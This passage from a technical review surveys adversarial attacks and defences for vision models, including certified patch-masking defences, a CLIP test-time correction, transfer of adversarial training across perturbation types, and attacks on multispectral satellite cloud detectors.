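| Cell 3 set to 9 | light | dark | light | dark (right) |
| Cells 1 and 6 set to 9 | light | light | light | light (wrong) |

In the first attack, the prediction under mask B differs from the majority prediction. Adding A, B or C as a second mask always gives "dark", so step 3 returns "dark". The same happens if the attacker changes any other single cell, because some mask always removes the changed cell.

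In the second attack, mask A removes only cell 1, mask C removes only cell 6, and mask B removes neither. All three predictions are wrong but agree, so the algorithm stops at step 1. The proof fails at the start of claim 1, "some mask hides the patch". Two-mask correctness still holds because it concerns only the clean strip. Masks A and C together would have removed both changes, but the algorithm tries pairs only after a disagreement.

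Even a contiguous patch can defeat these masks if it is too wide. Xiang and colleagues prove that when masks are m cells wide and placed s cells apart, at least one mask fully covers any patch of up to m − s + 1 cells. Here the limit is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 cell. A change to cells 2 and 3 falls partly under A and partly under B, so neither mask hides all of it.

The defender can again cover every two-cell attack by using masks that each hide two of the three pairs of cells. But any two different masks of this kind together hide the whole strip, and the classifier must give every blank strip the same answer, so it could certify strips of one class at most. Real images are large enough that two masks can leave part of the image visible. To defend against two patches, Xiang and colleagues treated each pair of their masks as a single mask. They certified 45.8% of a 500-image ImageNet sample against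 two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. If an attacker can change every pixel, a mask must hide the entire image to cover the attack.

### Patch size, accuracy and cost

The three defences can be compared on CIFAR-10 with a square patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 5×5 pixels at the original size.

| Defence | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Classifier runs per image |
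|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, middle setting | Detection | 90.6% | 62.1% | 676 |
| PatchGuard, 17×17 receptive fields | Recovery | 83.9% | 47.3% | 1 |
| PatchCleanser, 6×6 masks | Recovery | 98.7% | 89.1% | 36 if all agree, otherwise more |

Part of PatchCleanser's lead comes from its classifier, a large vision transformer that scores 99.0% without any defence, compared with 92.5% for the network inside Minority Reports. Xiang and colleagues also ran both methods with the same masks and a vision transformer on ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images and PatchCleanser 62.1%, as expected given that Minority Reports offers a weaker guarantee. At a matching clean accuracy of about 84%, the two certified similar shares, so PatchCleanser's ability to recover the label did little to reduce the share it certified in that test.

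A 2% patch on a 224×224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, each mask must be 64 pixels wide to leave no gaps, so it hides about 8% of the image. Certified accuracy falls as patches grow, to 46.1% for 64×64 patches and 20.5% for 112×112. PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of a 500-image sample against any rectangle covering 1% of the image, however long and thin, compared with 68.2% for squares of that area.

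Using more masks allows each to be smaller, which helps the classifier but takes longer. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds. Several later systems build on masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets the designer trade robustness against accuracy and speed, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) handles images with several correct labels, and *CertMask* (2025) cuts redundant mask evaluations.

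### CertVLA: masking for robot policies

All these methods depend on checking whether labels agree. A robot policy outputs numbers that describe a short sequence of movements, and covering part of the picture changes those numbers slightly even without an attack. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces exact agreement with a tolerance.

At each decision, the defence puts a first mask i on the camera image and records the action Aᵢ that the policy proposes. It then adds each second mask j, which gives Aᵢⱼ, and calculates

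score = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ

where d is the average difference between the two actions, scaled by the robot's range of movement. Qᵢⱼ is the difference that this pair of masks normally causes without an attack, taken as the 95th percentile over a set of clean runs. If the score stays within a threshold τ for every second mask, the robot carries out Aᵢ and the decision counts as certified. If no first mask passes, the robot uses the best available action without a certificate. An episode, meaning one full attempt at a task, is certified only if every decision in it is.

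The proof borrows one step from PatchCleanser. Some second mask must hide the patch, so a certified action lies within the tolerance of an action that the policy would have proposed from a clean image under the same two masks. This holds for any patch content, even if the patch moves between decisions. To guarantee that the robot finishes the task, Lu and colleagues also need to assume that every run within the tolerance succeeds. They support this assumption with tests of masked policies but do not prove it.

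The threat model lets the attacker change one connected region in each camera image, small enough to fit inside a square of known size. It treats the instruction and the joint readings as trusted.

The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of object-handling tasks, and patches from earlier work, including the single all-purpose patch in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025). With the defence on, the policy OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of attacked episodes, and every completed episode was certified. Another policy, π0, completed 83.5% of attacked episodes, and 61.75% were both completed and certified. A real robot arm succeeded in nine out of ten trials without a patch. When it was attacked, three out of ten trials were both successful and certified.

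PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is a bound over every possible patch, whereas these percentages count the episodes that passed under the patches Lu and colleagues tried. A different patch might make more decisions fail the check, and the robot would then act without a certificate. In this respect, the guarantee is closer to certified detection. The percentages also depend on the threshold, which in the main setting allows up to half of clean episodes to fail the check. A more lenient setting would certify more episodes, but with a looser tolerance.

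In their study of design choices, they started with patches 38 pixels wide, masks 75 pixels wide and an 8×8 set of masks, then varied these settings. Larger patches and larger masks both reduced the certified rate. With 64 masks, the algorithm runs the policy 66 times for one decision if the first mask passes, and up to 4,161 times if none does.

### Patches and patterned clothing

Someone can also wear an adversarial pattern that covers a whole shirt. The change is still local, but it is larger, and its size in the image depends on how far away the person stands. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that works without being given that size, but it has no certificate. "Spectral" in the title refers to coarse and fine detail in a picture, not bands of light.

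The defence looks for unusually strong contrast. It converts the image to grey and applies a wavelet transform, which measures detail at several scales. At the finest scale, it takes each 2×2 block of pixels, with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and computes three differences:

½(b + d − a − c), ½(c + d − a − b), ½(a + d − b − c)

The strength of the detail in a block is the square root of the sum of its squared detail coefficients. A uniform block scores 0, and a block with a black left column and a white right column scores 1. The transform then repeats the process on coarser versions of the image. The defence blurs regions where the strength, averaged over neighbouring blocks, exceeds a threshold, then passes the result to an object detector. The threshold is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each coarser one. Because people appear at different sizes,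 the defence repeats the blurring and detection with different numbers of scales and merges the detections.

An attacker who knows this can use a low-contrast pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a detector adversarially trained against small changes at every pixel. They tested it with adaptive attacks and measured how well it found people by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

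| Input | Adversarially trained detector | With wavelet masking added |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Patch on a flat card | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| Tiled pattern over clothing | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage pattern over clothing | 39.6 | 54.6 |

The defence needs both parts, since wavelet masking with an ordinary detector scored only 15.9 against the tiled pattern and 4.7 against camouflage. The full defence raised processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, a much smaller increase than PatchCleanser's, though PatchCleanser was measured on a different task and graphics card. In a separate test of the defence on ImageNet classifiers, between 79% and nearly 100% of attacks with patches covering 10% of the image failed, depending on the label the attacker wanted.

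Zhang and colleagues' argument for combining the two parts has a gap. They prove that a change of at most ε per pixel produces detail of at most 2ⁱε at scale i, but they then treat weak detail as a sign that the change must be small, which doesn't follow. A large area of flat colour has no detail inside it, however much it differs from the original. The defence also works on a grey copy, so a pattern of different colours with equal grey brightness produces no signal. One of their attacks explicitly minimised the detail and still left average precision at 88.0, so such patterns may be hard to turn into working attacks, though this test doesn't prove it.

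### Patches with noise

If something also disturbs the image outside the patch, a defence has no clean remainder to rely on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten undefended ImageNet classifiers on patched images with and without added random noise. The patches came from an existing collection and were designed to fool three of the ten. ResNet-50's accuracy was 82.70% on clean images, 60.85% with patches and 12.49% with patches plus impulse noise, which pushes scattered pixels to extreme values. A vision transformer lost much less accuracy, scoring 85.10%, 82.68% and 62.84% under the same three conditions.

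Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy under impulse noise alone, so the fall from 60.85% to 12.49% doesn't show whether the noise and the patch interact. Noise alone might have left ResNet-50 at 15%, in which case the patch would hardly matter, or at 75%, in which case the combination would have an effect that neither part has separately. The rise in ResNet-50's attack success rate, from 7.04% with patches to 30.34% with impulse noise added, hints at a real interaction. This rate evidently counts something narrower than any error, since patches alone caused errors on 39% of images. If it counts how often the model gives the label the patch was designed to produce, random noise would be unlikely to raise it without the patch. But Kumar and Agarwal don't report this rate for noise alone either.

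Among detectors trained to tell patched images from clean ones, the best classified about 99% of images correctly when the patches had been used in training. With new patches, the best accuracy was 79.9% on one dataset and 76.9% on the other, and noise lowered these figures by another five or six percentage points. None of these patches came from an adaptive attack.

The noise in these experiments is random, which affects what a masking defence can guarantee. If a camera produces noisy pictures, the defender can treat each noisy picture as the starting image and check two-mask correctness on it. PatchCleanser's proof then applies unchanged, although fewer images may pass. If the attacker chooses the noise, the classifier would have to be right under every pair of masks for every noise pattern within the attacker's limit. Checking one picture can't establish that, and only a mask covering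 the whole image would remove the noise.

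## Defences against small pixel changes

A mask can't remove a change that covers the whole picture, so defences against pixel-space perturbations rely on other assumptions about the attack. Adversarial training assumes the change stays within a small budget, and some newer defences also assume it has a particular pattern, such as fine detail. An attacker who uses a patch, new colours or a different norm may violate both assumptions.

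### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. It converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar in direction to the image's. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to recognise, but its accuracy on ImageNet falls from 63.9% on clean images to 0% under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

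Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, propose a defence (CSR) that works on each image as it arrives, without retraining CLIP. It depends on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across a picture. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while grass and fabric have many high ones. A low-pass filter keeps the slow variation and weakens the fast, which makes the picture slightly blurred. The procedure is:

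1. Apply a low-pass filter to the input x to get a blurred copy, x_low.
2. Compute the embeddings f(x) and f(x_low) and the cosine similarity between them.
3. If the similarity is at least 0.85, treat the image as clean and give it to CLIP unchanged.
4. Otherwise, look for a correction δ, of at most 4/255 per pixel, that makes this score as high as possible: sim(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − sim(f(x + δ), f(x)).
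5. Take three gradient steps of 2/255 and keep the version with the best score.

In steps 4 and 5, the defender essentially runs PGD. The first term of the score pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from that of the suspicious original. Across six general-purpose datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone and 69.8% with both. Blurring alone is much weaker than CSR because it also removes detail that CLIP needs. Over 16 datasets, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 34.5% with a low-pass filter, 58.1% with CSR and 1.0% for undefended CLIP. CSR lowered average clean accuracy only from 63.6% to 62.9%.

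CSR also did well at a budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues attacked it with APGD, the PGD-like part of AutoAttack, and measured 66.4% accuracy on the six general-purpose datasets. An adversarially trained version of CLIP scored 65.4%, but its clean accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 78.7% for CSR.

These scores probably overstate CSR's robustness, because the attacks targeted CLIP's embeddings and not the filter and the correction. On SUN397, a scene dataset, CSR scored 66.3% under attack and 63.0% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy, and these attacks must have missed more damaging changes. Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial images contain information about the boundary between classes, and that the correction uses it. An adaptive attacker could try to avoid revealing this information,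 or look for a change that moves f(x) and f(x_low) together and so passes the test in step 3.

### Why attacks tend to use fine detail

CSR's premise is that adversarial changes occur at middle and high frequencies. Nie and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by filtering out more and more fine detail. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise of 4/255 changed gradually, while those of adversarial images changed abruptly, even when the attack's budget was only 1/255. In four versions of CLIP's image encoder, 89% to 95% of the energy in the attacker's gradient was in the middle and high frequencies.

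This shows that fine detail makes an attack more efficient, but doesn't show that an attack needs it. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that high frequencies did at 2/255. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to use fine detail only when their ℓ∞ budget is tight.

Their mathematical argument has the same limit. According to the argument, for small changes, making an image agree with its blurred copy opposes the attack with a strength of about ‖JPδ‖², where P removes the low frequencies from the attacker's change δ, and J converts a change in pixels into a change in the embedding. If δ contains only low frequencies, Pδ is zero and there is no opposition.

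### A corner patch and a colour curve

Nie and colleagues tested two attacks outside the ℓ∞ threat model. One placed a 32×32 patch in a corner of the image, covering about 2% of it, and optimised the patch's pattern to produce a chosen label. The other, a functional attack, fitted a separate 64-piece curve to each of the red, green and blue channels. They also compared TTC, an earlier defence that also corrects the image, but only by pushing its embedding away from the original.

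| Accuracy on | CLIP, undefended | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 63.9% | 40.9% | 62.5% |
| Corner patch | 0.0% | 30.0% | 57.3% |
| Colour curves | 2.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

Both attacks almost completely defeat undefended CLIP. CSR recovers 57.3 percentage points against the patch and only 1.5 against the colour curves.

Averaging neighbouring pixels can remove fine-detail changes, but it doesn't undo a uniform change in brightness. Suppose every pixel in a grey row has a brightness of 0.4, and a filter replaces each one with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. If an attack that uses fine detail changes the row to 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and so on, the filter restores 0.4 everywhere. If a colour curve changes every pixel from 0.4 to 0.6, the filter leaves the row at 0.6.

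Real pictures have edges, but most of a picture varies slowly, so blurring a recoloured picture gives nearly the same result as recolouring a blurred one. The false colours are therefore in x_low too, which can defeat CSR in two ways. The embeddings f(x) and f(x_low) may move together, in which case their similarity stays above 0.85 and CSR doesn't correct the image. If the correction does run, it pulls the image towards a reference with the same false colours. Nie and colleagues blame this contaminated reference for the failure, although the 3.7% figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

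In effect, CSR treats the low frequencies as a trusted channel. The colour attack changes every frequency band, so it is an all-channel perturbation in this sense. The wavelet defence against patterned clothing misses flat areas of colour for a similar reason.

The patch result is encouraging but narrow, because the patch was always in a corner, usually away from the main object, and the 57.3% is accuracy under one attack. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of about 62% for patches of this size is a lower bound that holds for every position and pattern. CSR's filter is also too mild to erase a patch. If its radius of 40 is measured in cycles across the image, as is usual, it blurs a 224-pixel image by only about one pixel. That removes the fine pattern inside a patch but would leave broad shapes and flat colours, so an attacker who knows about the filter could build the patch from those.

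### Three ways to measure adversarial training

Adversarial training makes no explicit assumption about frequency, so it could also help against changes outside the set S used in training. Whether it does is easy to get wrong, because papers report three different quantities as "robustness":

- **Trained accuracy** is accuracy under the type of perturbation used in training, at the same budget.
- **Transfer accuracy** is accuracy under a type absent from training.
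- **Worst-of-several accuracy** is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack on a list. Some papers call it union accuracy.

Suppose two attacks are tested on the same 100 images, and each causes the model to misclassify 30 of them. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, so the average is also 70%. Worst-of-two accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. It is 70% if both attacks succeed on the same 30 images, but 40% if they succeed on entirely different ones. Average accuracy can therefore seem high even when an attacker who chooses the better attack for each image would usually succeed.

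Researchers were working on this problem by 2019. Tramèr and Boneh proved that two kinds of robustness can conflict, and proposed two training methods that later work still uses as baselines. AVG minimises the average loss over all the attack types, while MAX trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image. Maini, Wong and Kolter's work on unions of perturbations moved this selection inside PGD. At every step, their search compares the best move under each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. In the same period, another group released ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of "unforeseen" attacks that optimise structured distortions such as artificial snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns.

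### How far robustness transfers

Robustness transfers substantially between norms and to some limited colour changes, but only slightly to small spatial distortions. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 changes and another against ℓ∞ changes, then tested both under 12 attacks, including ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's limited recolouring attack, and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly from their original positions.

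| Test | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Artificial snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Worst of all 12 attacks | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ comes within 11 percentage points of the network trained on ℓ2 under ℓ2 attack. Transfer is weaker in the other direction, with the ℓ2 network trailing by about 22 points under ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ network also scores higher under ReColorAdv, which wasn't used in its training, than under the attack it was trained on. It keeps 75.9% under a distortion called "glitch", possibly because that attack is weak. Weakness can't fully explain the ReColorAdv score, because the two networks differ by nearly 23 points on that attack. The worst-of-12 figure is still close to zero, because it can't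 exceed the score under StAdv and the other attacks succeed on most of the images that StAdv misses.

Resistance to ReColorAdv also doesn't imply resistance to recolouring in general. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested five colour attacks on CIFAR-10. One of their comparison networks, PUAT, trains on adversarial images from a generator, not on any of the five attacks. It kept 54.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 25.5% under ℓ∞ attack, but only 7.1% under ReColorAdv and 1.2% under ACE, a colour-filter attack of the same family as the one that defeated CSR. These results don't contradict those of Dai and colleagues, who used different training methods and attack settings. Together, the two sets of results show that a claim of robustness to colour changes means little unless it specifies the attack and its limits.

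A small addition to training can increase transfer a great deal. Dai and colleagues proved a bound on the difference in average loss between two attacks:

difference ≤ M × average of (d₁ + d₂) + D

For each image, d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that attacks 1 and 2 can move the network's raw class scores. M limits how quickly the loss can change with those scores, and D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images grows. This suggests a penalty based on the known attack, attack 1, so training adds a multiple of d₁ to the loss.

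With a strong penalty, the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv and from 44.9% to 65.5% under ReColorAdv. (These figures come from a separate set of runs, so the starting values differ slightly from those in the table.) Accuracy under ℓ2 attack stayed at about 70%. Worst-of-four accuracy, with ℓ∞ as the fourth attack, rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and training took twice as long. But the bound also contains d₂, which a trainer can't calculate for an attack nobody has thought of yet, so it gives reason to hope that robustness will transfer but doesn't guarantee it. Across all 12 attacks, the best worst-case accuracy with any of the penalties was 8.4%.

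A much larger study gives similar evidence for norms. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three fine-tuning methods and six small datasets. All training used ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The 23 perturbation types used in testing were four attacks under each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of aerial photographs, the best combination scored above 80% in every category, including clean images.

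A large convolutional network scored highest overall, averaging about 66% across the six datasets and five categories (clean images, the three norms and common corruptions). That average includes clean accuracy and accuracy under the trained norm, so it doesn't measure transfer alone. Training also included random shifts in brightness and contrast, which are both among the test corruptions, so not all the corruptions were new. The tests cycled through the attacks in each category, using one per image, so the results are closer to an average than a worst case. The tests did not include patches or optimised colour attacks.

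The study also reports an average correlation of about 0.80 between the networks' rankings in different categories, so a network that ranks high on one kind of perturbation tends to rank high on the others. This helps in choosing a network, but it doesn't mean that training on one kind of perturbation made the networks robust to another. Better pretraining could also explain the correlation, because it would raise a network's scores in every category, including clean accuracy.

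### Transfer between budgets

Robustness also transfers when the type of perturbation stays the same and only its size changes. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 network at each of several ℓ∞ budgets. At a test budget of 4/255, accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 51.0% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 65.5% with adversarial training at 4/255. Training at a quarter of the test budget therefore gave more than three-quarters of the accuracy gain. Robustness transferred less well to a test budget of 8/255, where the network trained at 1/255 scored 20.5%, less than half the 43.1% scored by the network trained at 8/255.

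Training at a larger budget than the test budget is safer, as expected from the inclusion argument. The network trained at 8/255 scored 65.7% at a test budget of 4/255, slightly better than the one trained at 4/255. However, the 8/255 network's clean accuracy was only 84.1%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

To avoid that loss, Hou and Liu built a network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. When this input matches the attack, the network scores 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. In practice, though, the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. With the input fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.4% and accuracy at 8/255 is still 45.2%, both better than the ordinary specialist. With the input fixed at zero, accuracy at 8/255 falls to 11.7%. The method is less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200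 classes, where the larger of their two networks scores 21.8% at 8/255 even with the correct input, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

### Training against several perturbations

If robustness to one attack doesn't transfer well enough to others, a developer can train on every attack they know about, but different attacks may require conflicting changes to the network. Xie and colleagues give a geometric explanation of this conflict for pixel noise and colour changes.

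Let g again be the gradient of the loss. For small changes, an ℓ2 attack raises the loss by its budget times the length of g, so a robust network must have a short g. To ignore colour changes, a network must have a g with no component in the directions that recolour the image. The network must also distinguish the classes, which Xie and colleagues express as a minimum response along some direction u.

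Suppose there are only two directions, colour and everything else, and that u = (3, 4). The network must satisfy g · u ≥ 20. The shortest g that does so is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 but leaves the network sensitive to colour, with a strength of 2.4. The shortest g that ignores colour is (0, 5), which has length 5 and so makes the ℓ2 attack 25% more effective.

The conflict depends on colour being useful for the task. If u were (0, 4), the shortest g would already ignore colour, and the network could resist both attacks with no additional trade-off. The proof also assumes that colour changes are small, although actual colour attacks make large ones. It covers norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which include ℓ2 but not ℓ∞.

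Their experiments show the conflict in practice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they trained models with several methods on two norm-limited attacks and five colour attacks, then tested them on the same seven, so the results measure accuracy on attacks seen in training, not transfer to new ones. Mean-AT averages the losses across attacks, and RAMP is designed to balance robustness between norms. The last column gives each method's lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is an upper bound on its worst-of-seven accuracy.

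| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ACE (colour) | Average of seven | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AT | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| RAMP | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% | 13.6% |

TaFD, the paper's own method, uses the frequency difference that defeats CSR. Norm-limited attacks mostly add fine detail, while ACE shifts colours smoothly across the picture. TaFD groups the training attacks by their frequency patterns, trains a small classifier to recognise the group from the image, and sends each image through filters specialised for that group. It has the highest average score and the highest minimum score of the three methods, but its ℓ∞ accuracy is only about half of RAMP's. Five of the seven attacks are colour attacks, so the average favours methods that handle colour well.

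An obvious way to attack TaFD is to fool the small classifier. Xie and colleagues tried this by adding a second goal to the attack. For ℓ∞ changes, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero, but the whole system made no more errors than under the standard attack. They infer that disguising a change also weakens it. That may be right, but they also found that the second goal interfered with the first during the search, even for an attack that failed to fool the classifier. The test shows that this combined attack works poorly, but a better one may exist.

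In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how training on one attack affects robustness to others. They considered 21 attacks, 18 of them "semantic" ones such as fog, blur and colour shifts. Starting from a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes, they fine-tuned briefly on one attack at a time and measured accuracy under the others before and after. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Across all the pairs they measured, total losses were larger than total gains.

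Training on all 21 attacks together worked much better. Wang and colleagues' method picks one attack for each training step, favouring those that have recently reduced the loss without raising it for others. Average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 52.9% under the three norm-limited attacks, and from 35.9% to 50.7% under the 18 semantic attacks. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.9% to 85.3%. They had adjusted the strength of the semantic attacks until most of them left the original network with between 20% and 60% accuracy, so the starting figure of 35.9% does not measure natural transfer.

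Most of the improvement came from including the attacks, and little came from how the method chose between them. Picking attacks at random gave an overall average of 51.4%, compared with 51.8% when the method chose them, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A method that calculates all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.1% but took about 20 times as long. These figures are all averages, so they don't measure how many images would survive an attacker who could choose among the 21.

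New attacks may also appear after a developer has finished training. Dai and colleagues simulated this by introducing four attacks in turn: ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColorAdv. Fine-tuning only on the newest attack made the network lose much of its earlier robustness. Fine-tuning on StAdv reduced accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%, and fine-tuning on ℓ∞ then reduced accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. By the end, worst-of-four accuracy was 2.5%.

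Mixing the old attacks back in, choosing the more damaging ones more often, and adding the penalty on class scores raised that figure to 34.9%. The whole sequence took 27 hours of training, compared with 61 hours for training from scratch with MAX on all four attacks. Dai and colleagues point out that the sequential method has higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10, 58.9% compared with 54.2% for MAX, although training from scratch did better on the two other datasets they tried. MAX still has higher worst-of-four accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 37.4%, so it is the better defence there against an attacker who can choose among the four.

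## Spectral bands and multiple sensors

A designer can give a model more kinds of data instead of training it against more attacks. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can trace the shape of a truck that also appears in a colour photograph. A painted field may look like forest to the eye but not in infrared light. These channels carry some of the same information about the scene, so an attacker who falsifies one still has to account for the others.

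Redundancy protects a system only if the attacker cannot change some channels, or at least finds them hard to change consistently with the rest. The model must also rely on the clean channels when an altered one contradicts them. Satellite studies show how much protection depends on which channels the attacker can change. Studies of sensor fusion, in which one model combines data from several sensors, show that models often ignore clean channels.

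### Painting the ground to fool a cloud detector

Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time, so some satellites carry a small neural network that discards cloudy images before sending data to the ground. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) investigated whether someone on the ground could make such a network discard a clear image. They based their detector on CloudScout, which was built for a European Space Agency mission, and trained their version on images from Sentinel-2, a satellite that records 13 spectral bands. Like CloudScout, their detector read only three bands.

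The attacker in this study lays a painted pattern on the ground. Du and colleagues measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light, adjusted for the spectrum of sunlight, and averaged the result over each band to get 13 numbers for each paint. They required each pixel of the pattern to be a mixture of these sets of numbers, with weights that add up to 1. The attacker can therefore change all 13 bands, but not independently of one another.

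The pattern covered 100×100 pixels of a 512×512-pixel scene, about 4% of its area. The table gives the share of clear scenes that each detector still labelled clear.

| Detector | Pattern | Labelled clear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bands | None | 100% |
| 3 bands | Any values | 3% |
| 3 bands | Mixtures of paints | 12% |
| 3 bands | Mixtures close to a single real paint | 19% |
| 3 bands, two larger networks | Mixtures close to a single real paint | 38% and 25% |
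| 13 bands | Mixtures close to a single real paint | 96% |

Using all the bands almost defeated the attack. Du and colleagues optimised a new pattern for each detector, so the 96% isn't just the result of a three-band pattern failing to transfer. Larger networks with three bands did much worse, which suggests that the robustness came from the extra bands, not the extra weights.

However, they tested the 13-band detector only against patterns limited to real paints. Against three bands, this limit weakened the attack only slightly, since an unrestricted pattern left 3% of scenes correct and a realistic one left 19%. These results don't show whether 13 bands would also stop an attacker who could set each band separately. The tests were also simulations, because at Sentinel-2's resolution the pattern would have to be two kilometres wide.

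Extra bands can even help an attacker hide a pattern. When Du and colleagues also required the pattern to match the surrounding terrain in visible light, the pattern still fooled the three-band detector in 72% of clear scenes with hill camouflage and 63% with desert camouflage. The camouflage had to match the terrain only in red, green and blue, and two of the detector's three bands lie outside those colours.

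### Attackers who edit the data

An attacker who can edit the image file doesn't need paint and can set each band separately. If vulnerability grows with the number of inputs, as theory predicts for untrained networks, extra bands could make a system more vulnerable to this attacker.

Ortiz, Fuentes and colleagues (2018), in *On the Defense Against Adversarial Examples Beyond the Visible Spectrum*, took the view that models using more than red, green and blue are easier to fool, because there is more to modify. They proposed a check on whether two bands agree. It uses a wetness index computed from two shortwave-infrared bands, with readings b₂ and b₄:

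wetness = (b₂ − b₄) / (b₂ + b₄)

The index tends to be uniform within an object, so changes that push the two bands in different directions stand out. If the readings at one pixel are 100 and 80, the index is 0.11. An attack that changes them to 108 and 72 raises the index to 0.20. Ortiz and colleagues trained a small network to tell index images of attacked inputs from clean ones. Its accuracy was between 83% and 95% against changes of 2 brightness steps, 99% at 4 steps and 100% at 8 or more.

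The attacks in these tests targeted only the network that labels the land, not the check. An attacker who knew about the check could multiply both readings by 1.1, giving 110 and 88, and the index would stay at 0.11. They could also change only the other bands, which would leave the detector's index picture unchanged. Either restriction might weaken the attack, but Ortiz and colleagues didn't test this.

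The problem is more complicated in hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands. Neighbouring bands are strongly correlated, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* that adversarial changes therefore spread along the spectrum and distort the pattern that identifies a material. With ordinary adversarial training, a standard network kept 72.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on one dataset but 27.5% on another. A training method designed for radar and ordinary optical images did worse on both, at 25.2% and 3.6%.

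On images of the University of Pavia, the adversarially trained network's remaining errors also clustered. It tended to mislabel other classes as "meadows", and a disproportionate share of these errors were on bare soil. Zhang and colleagues found no such clustering in two datasets of ordinary satellite images. They attribute the Pavia clustering to distorted spectra, but "meadows" is also by far the largest class in that dataset, so uneven class sizes may explain part of the effect.

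An attacker can also design changes to fit these correlations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral Spatial Dependencies*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that identify tissue in hyperspectral images of the brain and bile duct. Their method computes the gradient, gives more weight to the bands and regions that matter most to the classifier, and then pools the result over neighbouring pixels and several scales. This produces smooth, coordinated changes instead of independent noise at each pixel. They report that the attack impaired recognition of tumour regions more than earlier attacks did, while keeping the changes small. A check for unnatural jumps between neighbouring values would find fewer of them in such an image.

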